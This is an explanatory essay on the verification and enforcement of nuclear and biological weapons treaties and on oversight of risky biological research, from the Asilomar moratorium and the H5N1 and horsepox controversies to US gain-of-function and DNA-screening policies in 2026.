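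The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the ban on nuclear tests to underground explosions. Its organisation built a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories that detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Testing has declined even though the treaty is still not in force.

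### Counting missiles

American and Soviet negotiators chose what to limit partly based on what satellites could observe. Their 1972 agreements froze the number of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Missile silos are large concrete structures that take many months to build and stay in one place. The shipyards that built missile submarines were also visible from space. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them.

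The satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. Both countries took advantage of this by fitting several warheads to each missile, so warhead numbers rose steeply while launcher numbers stayed under their limit. A treaty designed around what is easy to check runs this risk, because competition tends to move to whatever it leaves out.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. A total ban was easier to check than a numerical limit because finding a single banned missile would prove a violation. Inspectors watched the destruction and lived for years beside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed equipment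 that could X-ray shipments leaving it.

Such intrusive checks had been unthinkable in 1946, and better technology was probably not the main reason they became possible. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut military spending and improve relations. Each side could also survive the other's betrayal, in Jervis's terms, because both had so many other nuclear weapons that losing a whole class of missiles, or being cheated over a few of them, would not have left either defenceless.

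Detection did not guarantee compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 agreement on missile defences forbade it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, having run out of penalties strong enough to make Russia give up the missile.

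### Guarding the material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It allows the five countries that had tested them before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep them for the time being and obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and receive access to civilian nuclear technology. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that leaving a few countries with the technology gave them a reason to enforce the rules against everyone else. This arrangement also made the treaty unequal, which other members have resented ever since.

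Members without nuclear weapons have to accept safeguards, a system of checks run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors do not search for bombs. They keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, much as an auditor checks a company's money. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50, ships 40 and has 108 left, 2 kilograms are missing. Inspectors check the plant's figures by weighing and sampling the material, which they monitor between visits with seals and cameras.

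This works because a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs in nature in useful quantities. Making either normally takes large specialised plants and leaves traces that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. But inspectors can never account for all the material exactly. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as a rough measure of the plutonium needed for one bomb. A very large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. At such plants, inspectors have to rely much more on watching the process itself.

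Before the 1990s, inspectors mostly visited sites that a government had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement giving inspectors access to more places and information. Many countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary, and Libya still secretly bought parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

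Inspectors detected North Korea's violation, but penalties did not stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. Years of negotiations, aid and sanctions followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its leaders evidently valued the weapon more than anything other governments were prepared to take away.

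### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that ten might have them by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine countries have them now. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about a fifth of the peak in the 1980s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

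The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some credit for its members' good record. It let neighbours who distrusted each other renounce nuclear weapons together, with inspectors to reassure both sides. But countries that did not want nuclear weapons had little reason not to join, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, so the record is also partly a result of which countries chose to join.

American protection is another explanation. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but each could expect the United States to defend it. Trager thinks such guarantees helped make the non-proliferation system acceptable to countries it would otherwise have put at a disadvantage. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret weapons work, and it could threaten to withdraw help that both badly needed. Losing that help would have been a penalty in the sense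 used above, though no treaty specified it.

Sweden, which had no formal American security guarantee, did serious research on a nuclear bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, then dropped the idea after a long domestic argument about its cost and usefulness. Many governments may have wanted the bomb less than forecasters supposed. Forecasts of the time relied heavily on which countries would be able to build one. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, so he had reason to describe what might happen without it.

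Trager cites scholars who argue that the treaty has done more harm than good, because sharing civilian technology led some countries to develop weapons they would not otherwise have sought. India is a plausible example, although it never joined the treaty. It made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Safeguards, alliances and lack of interest probably each explain part of the gap between forecast and result, and they probably reinforced one another. When inspectors warned of a violation, it usually took a powerful ally to make the government stop.

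### Nuclear controls in 2026

Several of these controls have since weakened or disappeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), stopped exchanging the data the treaty required, although both governments said they were still keeping to the limits.

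Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, and that China refuses to take part. Both positions are understandable, because limits that excluded China would leave it free to catch up, while limits that included it could keep it behind the United States and Russia, which still have far more warheads. In November 2026 the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

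The restraint on testing is also under strain. At the end of October 2025, Trump ordered what he now calls the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that a different department is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by his vice president and defence secretary did not settle whether he wanted nuclear explosions or missile tests. Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. Russia says it is keeping its own moratorium but would respond to a real American test, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

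Experts interviewed by Losey (2025, *Experts*) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, and to use the chance to catch up. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China fewer than 50, so China would probably learn more from a new round. This gives the United States a good reason not to resume testing, even if it considers only its own advantage.

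The accusation against China concerns the kind of test that is hardest to detect, a small nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity. The surrounding rock absorbs less of the shock, so distant seismometers record a fainter signal. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that imitated such a test with ordinary explosives to improve detection. Once in force, the 1996 treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but nine more countries must ratify it first, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

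The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how to strengthen it. Their four-week review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document, the third failure in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to a dispute over whether the text should mention Iran's violations. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a statement about improving the review process. The five recognised nuclear powers had also removed passages committing them to negotiate on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Review conferences work by consensus, so any of the 191 members can block agreement.

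Iran is a more serious test of safeguards than the failed conference. It enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while insisting that its programme was civilian. The United States bombed several of its nuclear sites in June 2025, and American and Israeli air strikes began a wider war in February 2026, which Trump said was meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb. By the end of the conference, Iran had still not let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The war left inspectors knowing less about what remained of Iran's nuclear programme.

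### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research, without waiting for any other country to do the same. His advisers thought biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also saw that these weapons might become a cheap way for poorer countries to threaten the United States, so the country would be safer if everyone regarded them as unacceptable.

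The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that they cannot justify for peaceful purposes. But the convention created no body to check compliance. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself.

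The lack of inspectors did not seem a great weakness at the time. Trager explains that some powerful countries thought biological weapons were less effective than others they had, so they cared less about being cheated. In terms of the compliance condition, governments assumed that a country would gain almost nothing by cheating on the biological weapons ban. He thinks the later Chemical Weapons Convention included monitoring because armies took chemical weapons more seriously.

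### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

Soviet leaders disagreed, and within about two years of signing the convention they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that used civilian pharmaceutical work as cover for weapons research. Biopreparat and military laboratories built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people by the 1980s. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that it had prepared smallpox for use in missiles and could produce the virus by the tonne.

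Historians have suggested several reasons for this. Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American renunciation was a trick, and American intelligence may have encouraged this by feeding them false reports about continuing weapons work. Ambitious Soviet biologists had also told the leadership that genetic engineering would make much better weapons, and military money was a way to rebuild a science that Stalin had wrecked. Suspicion of the United States would have made cheating seem more worthwhile, and the convention did nothing to deter it.

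An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated hospital records. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and raised the matter with Moscow in 1980, but they had no right to visit. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised Nixon's government to renounce biological weapons, for years thought the meat explanation was plausible.

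President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson and his colleagues were then able to interview survivors and victims' families and map where people had been in early April. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in the direction the wind had blown on 2 April. Sheep and cows had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The researchers estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept tissue samples, which confirmed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

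It took 13 years to establish what had happened in a city of over a million people. The most important information about the wider programme came from defectors, beginning with the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, rather than from any provision of the convention. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was finished because it was the size of a large office block and had to be built outdoors, but a factory that fills bombs with anthrax can look the same from above as one that makes vaccines.

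Trager nonetheless thinks the convention has been valuable. He notes that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that a scientist could not openly admit to working on them. This probably makes it harder to recruit staff and share results. He concedes that nobody can say with confidence what governments would have built without the convention. The Soviet case shows that the stigma did not stop a government that could keep its scientists quiet.

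### Whether anyone can inspect biology

Members spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added checks to the convention. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. International staff would have made routine visits to some of them and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further work on it. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of the country's defences against biological attack.

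This objection rested on the view that biology is too dual-use to inspect. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Many dangerous organisms occur naturally, so finding one proves little. A laboratory can also destroy its samples in an hour and later regrow them from a tiny amount. Defensive research makes the problem worse because scientists may need to create a threat to study it. Shortly after the United States rejected the protocol, the *New York Times* revealed that American officials had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to see how it worked. The officials considered this legal, but the same work in another country would have looked very suspicious.

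False alarms are a particular difficulty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 laboratories are hiding weapons work. Inspectors correctly flag 90% of these but also flag 5% of the innocent ones. They will accuse 9 guilty laboratories and about 50 innocent ones, so an accusation will be right only about 15% of the time. Few governments would impose a heavy penalty on that evidence. A second inspection can help a great deal. If it has the same accuracy and its errors are independent, about 77% of the laboratories that fail both will be guilty. (These numbers are invented, and real errors would rarely be so independent.)

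Supporters of inspection also point to Iraq, where United Nations inspectors found no biological weapons at first after the Gulf War. They then learned from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The inspectors had used the same kind of accounting that the IAEA applies to plutonium, and it worked on dual-use material. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions, and the inspectors had authority that no great power would accept at home. Even so, Iraq took four years to make the admission.

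Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention regularly visit civilian factories that handle dual-use chemicals, under rules designed to protect commercial secrets. This suggests that companies can tolerate such inspections. By 2023, the convention's members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The inspections do not stop every violation, since Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

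American officials were probably right that the protocol would have missed a small, careful programme, but the compliance condition requires only that detection be likely enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A programme as big as the Soviet one needed test sites, explosion chambers and thousands of workers, and regular visits would have made these riskier to hide. British and American experts who toured four Soviet laboratories in January 1991 left convinced that the country had an offensive programme, even though their hosts denied it.

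The objection is more serious for the kind of weapon that could threaten civilisation. A government that wants to use anthrax on a battlefield needs large amounts, since anthrax does not spread from person to person. With a contagious virus, a single room and a few vials might be enough. A nuclear bomb requires a minimum quantity of fissile material, which helps inspectors. Biological weapons have no comparable minimum, so inspections would be least reliable for the most dangerous weapons.

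After 2001 the convention's members met regularly but did not negotiate on verification for two decades. In December 2022 their review conference created a working group on strengthening the convention, whose subjects included compliance and verification, according to an American statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed on a first package of measures, including a body to review scientific developments, but could not reach the required consensus. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI-based verification system. He did not explain how the system would distinguish vaccine factories from weapons factories, or who would supply its data. The convention's permanent staff, which the 2022 conference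 agreed to increase from three people to four, has no power to conduct inspections.

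## Biological research risks taken by single laboratories and firms

The Biological Weapons Convention permits research for peaceful purposes, so it does not specify which civilian experiments are too dangerous. Governments could decide this, but they have often left the decision to the scientists who want to do the work and to its funders.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer of the University of California and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found a way to join DNA from different organisms. The result, recombinant DNA, worried many of their colleagues. One fear, recounted in The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that a common laboratory bacterium given the wrong genes might spread cancer. In April 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences met, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, the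 committee recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and safety guidelines drawn up by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research.

The committee had no power to enforce the moratorium, but no violation came to light. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and Boyer and Cohen themselves signed the request. Most researchers relied on public funding, and none yet had a product to sell. The request covered only a few kinds of experiment, and scientists could expect a decision within months.

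About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that a few experiments should stay off limits. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request to pause some of this research, was among the few who opposed the new rules.

In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues described the meeting's purpose as reviewing the science and discussing how to deal with potential biohazards. The organisers deliberately left out the ethics of altering human beings. They also left out biological weapons, although Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding its weapons programme.

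The guidelines that NIH issued in 1976 bound only institutions that received its funding. Commercial competition soon put pressure on compliance. In 1977 a University of California team racing to copy the insulin gene used material that NIH had not yet approved. The team later destroyed the results and started again. Genentech, which Boyer had helped to found two years after signing the moratorium request, was in the same race. The guidelines did not bind it, though it said it would follow them.

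Several bills to extend the guidelines to private laboratories failed in Congress, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted on its own. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied the question. The next year the city made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within its limits, whoever funded it. The rules evidently did not drive the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

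NIH has not closed this gap. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including naturally occurring germs. But NIH's table of changes (2026) shows that the policy would still apply only to institutions the agency supports.

Recombinant DNA proved much safer than many had feared, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists will wait a few months for a decision, but weak evidence that they would permanently give up something they valued.

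### Airborne bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely passes from one person to another. By the end of 2011 the World Health Organization had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, but about 60% of them were fatal. That year two teams reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

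The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which genetic changes health authorities should watch for. Scientists have since checked wild strains for those changes, so the work had some use. Critics replied that surveillance was too patchy to give much warning, and that a wild virus might become contagious through different changes.

NIH could have stopped the experiments by refusing to fund them. Almost nobody else could intervene until the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, by which time the viruses existed. In December 2011 a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended leaving out key details, but it could not order the journals to comply. In March 2012 it reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government had more power over publication,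 because it insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. It granted the licence in April, and both papers came out that year.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year. As in 1974, a small group of scientists who knew one another kept their word, even though they were rivals. But the researchers who paused the work also decided when to resume it, and their careers depended on it. In January 2013 they declared the pause over except where governments were still writing rules, so scientists with American funding had to wait.

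### Horsepox

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the only known stocks of the virus are in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2017 news spread that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had used synthetic DNA to make horsepox, a close relative of the smallpox virus that no longer seems to exist in nature. An American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, paid for the work.

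Pandora Report (2024) lists the researchers' three reasons for synthesising horsepox: to show that it could be done, to create a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to develop a smallpox vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, was mainly interested in the vaccine. He told KPBS (2018) that historical writings pointed to horsepox as the possible source of the original smallpox vaccine, and he hoped a vaccine based on it would be safer than modern ones. Evans also argued that governments needed to accept that such synthesis was possible and plan for it.

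The objection to synthesising horsepox was that the same techniques could help somebody recreate smallpox. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) describes the techniques as directly applicable to smallpox. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, thought the work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would rule out some malicious actors. Both views may be right, because publication probably did little to help an amateur, but it removed doubts that might have deterred a capable government or a skilled group.

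Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis of horsepox by Evans's team was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He pointed out that the consequences could be terrible even if only one scientist in a hundred pursued research that everyone should avoid. The case fits because other laboratories had the skills to make a poxvirus but had not done so, and because nobody could take the knowledge back once the team had published it.

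Many of the other laboratories may have held back because they had no use for horsepox, rather than because they thought the project harmful. Tonix also had a financial motive. DiEuliis and colleagues note that a successful smallpox vaccine could qualify for American incentives, including a voucher for faster review of another drug. The holder can sell the voucher, and companies had sold similar ones for as much as $350 million. Tonix would keep any money from such a sale, while the risk of a smallpox outbreak fell on everyone. Willingness to put others at risk for private gain therefore seems at least as good an explanation for the project as honest misjudgement, although both could apply.

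Several institutions could have stopped the project. Evans told his university and Canadian regulators about it, and they let it proceed. According to a WHO advisory committee's report, the researchers suspected that the officials had not fully appreciated the project's significance. American rules did not apply, because the work took place in Canada with private money and horsepox was not on the American list of agents needing special review. Two leading journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS One* published it in January 2018 after its own committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The unilateralist's curse also affects journals, because authors can keep submitting a paper until one editor accepts it.

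Little happened afterwards to discourage a repeat. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of the smallpox virus. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### The edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. He said he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers carried. But doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus, and other scientists found that the edits had not gone as planned.

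The danger fell mainly on the three children and perhaps their descendants, so this was not a civilisation-level risk. The case matters because He broke one of the clearest norms in biology. Three years earlier, an international summit had concluded that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed to it. Scientists generally accepted this norm, but no one had required He to commit to it.

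He Jiankui had also confided in several American scientists, including the Nobel laureate Craig Mello. Some of them objected, but none alerted the Chinese authorities. The hospital's ethics committee might have stopped him, but a court later found that he had used forged ethics documents. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he did but set no penalty.

He Jiankui's embryo editing drew a much stronger reaction than the horsepox work. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. A Chinese law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. The law probably makes another attempt in China less likely, but it does not apply elsewhere. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing and promised not to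 proceed unless it could show that the technique was safe.

### The chance of a laboratory pandemic

The bird flu experiments led Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, to estimate the chance that such research would cause a pandemic. They published the estimate in 2014 in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American high-containment laboratories that handled the most strictly regulated germs had reported four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infection with a contagious new flu would spread out of control, which outbreak models put at 5% to 60%. The result is a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

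"Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens" (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates that each year of work on virulent, transmissible influenza viruses in one laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. It puts the expected death toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million people for each of those years. Together, these figures imply that a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between about 1% and 10%.

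Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these figures did not apply to his laboratory. He estimated that an infection there would occur less than once in a million years and a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accidental infection in one laboratory per year | About 0.2% | Below 1 in 1 million |
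| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 5% to 60% | About 1 in 33,000 (implied by his other figures) |
| Chance of a pandemic per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk of a pandemic is between 3 million and 33 million times Fouchier's, mostly because they disagree about how much extra precautions help. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of ordinary high-containment laboratories. Fouchier lowered his estimate for each of his laboratory's additional measures, such as vaccinating staff, giving them antiviral drugs and quarantining anyone exposed. He multiplied these reductions together, which is correct only if the measures fail independently.

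A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a laboratory has five precautions, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. But if there is even a 1% chance of some common cause that defeats them all, such as a worker who doesn't realise which virus is in the tube, the risk is about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. (These numbers are invented.)

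In 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1, a deadly one, and sent it to another laboratory, where researchers discovered the mistake only after their chickens died. Nobody caught the virus, but precautions chosen for a mild strain offer little protection against a deadly one. SARS also escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004 by infecting workers, and the Beijing outbreak killed one person.

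Fouchier was right that the American figures were a poor match for his laboratory. None of the four infections involved a virus, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be a quarter of the estimate or more than double it. A virus that spreads between ferrets also might not spread between people. But even if his laboratory were a hundred times safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the expected toll would be between 20 and 14,000 deaths a year, so he would still need to show a substantial benefit. The risk is negligible only under his own much lower estimate, which depends on a level of reliability that nobody has demonstrated.

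The consultancy Gryphon Scientific later carried out a risk assessment for the American government and found too little data on human error to calculate the absolute risk with confidence. Better reporting of accidents and near misses would help, but laboratories that fear losing funding have a reason not to report them.

### American rules from 2014 to 2026

The White House intervened because of the accidents of 2014. The government tried first to pause the most dangerous experiments, then to review them, and then to ban them.

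| Date | What the government did | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous | Asked other researchers to stop voluntarily |
| December 2017 | Resumed funding, with a special review for projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic germ | Depended on agencies referring projects to the reviewers |
| May 2024 | Announced a broader policy covering more agents and experiments, due to start on 6 May 2025 | Applied to institutions with federal money |
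| May 2025 | Ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and a replacement for the 2024 policy | Left most of the details for later |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding for such research and set up a central review body for borderline cases | Still relied on federal funding |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily or evading a vaccine. By 2021, the 2017 review system had considered only three projects, partly because the agencies that wanted to fund the research also decided which projects to refer for review.

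President Trump signed the 2025 order one day before the 2024 policy was due to start. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for that policy, and that the order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The still unproven suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan helped drive the change. The deadline passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still paying for risky work on viruses.

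The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a germ more contagious or recreating an extinct one. It drops the fixed list of agents that earlier rules relied on. Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls under the ban or might do so. If it might, an independent body with members from science, security and law enforcement must review it. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

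The ban would almost certainly cover the H5N1 experiments and probably the horsepox work, if federal money paid for them. Dropping the list closes one of the gaps that horsepox exposed. But many ordinary experiments might also fit the wording. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. It wants the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead.

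That objection deserves weight, because scientists sometimes need to alter a virus to learn how to treat it. A researcher who risks a five-year funding ban may avoid useful work that only looks suspicious. The policy does exempt essential medical products and allows faster reviews in emergencies, and it is too early to know how strictly officials will read the definitions. But the Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate suggests that allowing a few very dangerous experiments could do far more harm than delaying many useful ones.

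The policy's larger gap is in privately funded research. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations will need new legislation. The policy does cover some privately funded work indirectly. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions taking federal life sciences money must assess all their life sciences research, including some that other sponsors pay for. They must also report dangerous projects to their main federal funder every year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to take similar precautions, and is warned that failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later.

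Federal law still requires such a company, like any other laboratory, public or private, to register before working with certain listed germs and toxins. But registration mainly controls who may hold them and how securely, and horsepox was not on that list either. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) used horsepox as an example of the danger from private research. The 2026 policy would still not cover a similar project by a foreign university and a company that took no American money.

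It also would not reach Chinese or European scientists funded by their own governments. In May 2013, for example, a team in Harbin published work on hybrid flu viruses, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. The new policy bars American funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and encourages other governments to end such experiments. Cutting off funding removes American responsibility for the work, but also one of the few ways the United States had to influence how carefully foreign laboratories did it.

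### Screening DNA orders

Making a virus from scratch requires synthetic DNA, and most of the companies that sell it already check their customers and look for orders that match a dangerous organism. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that the technology could be misused. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily.

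Competition weakens this arrangement because careless companies can charge less and deliver faster than careful ones, which pay for the checks and turn some customers away. That may be why major American suppliers support a law that would cover the whole market, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. Under the policy, new benchtop DNA machines must refuse jobs that the screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Full enforcement begins in October 2027.

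NTI considers this a workable system with real penalties, but private laboratories, companies and individuals remain free to buy elsewhere. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone because running one system is simpler than running two, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen at all.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes several experts who broadly welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA, and that it applies only in the United States. Drew Endy of Stanford worried that NIST might not get the money to do so much work in so little time.

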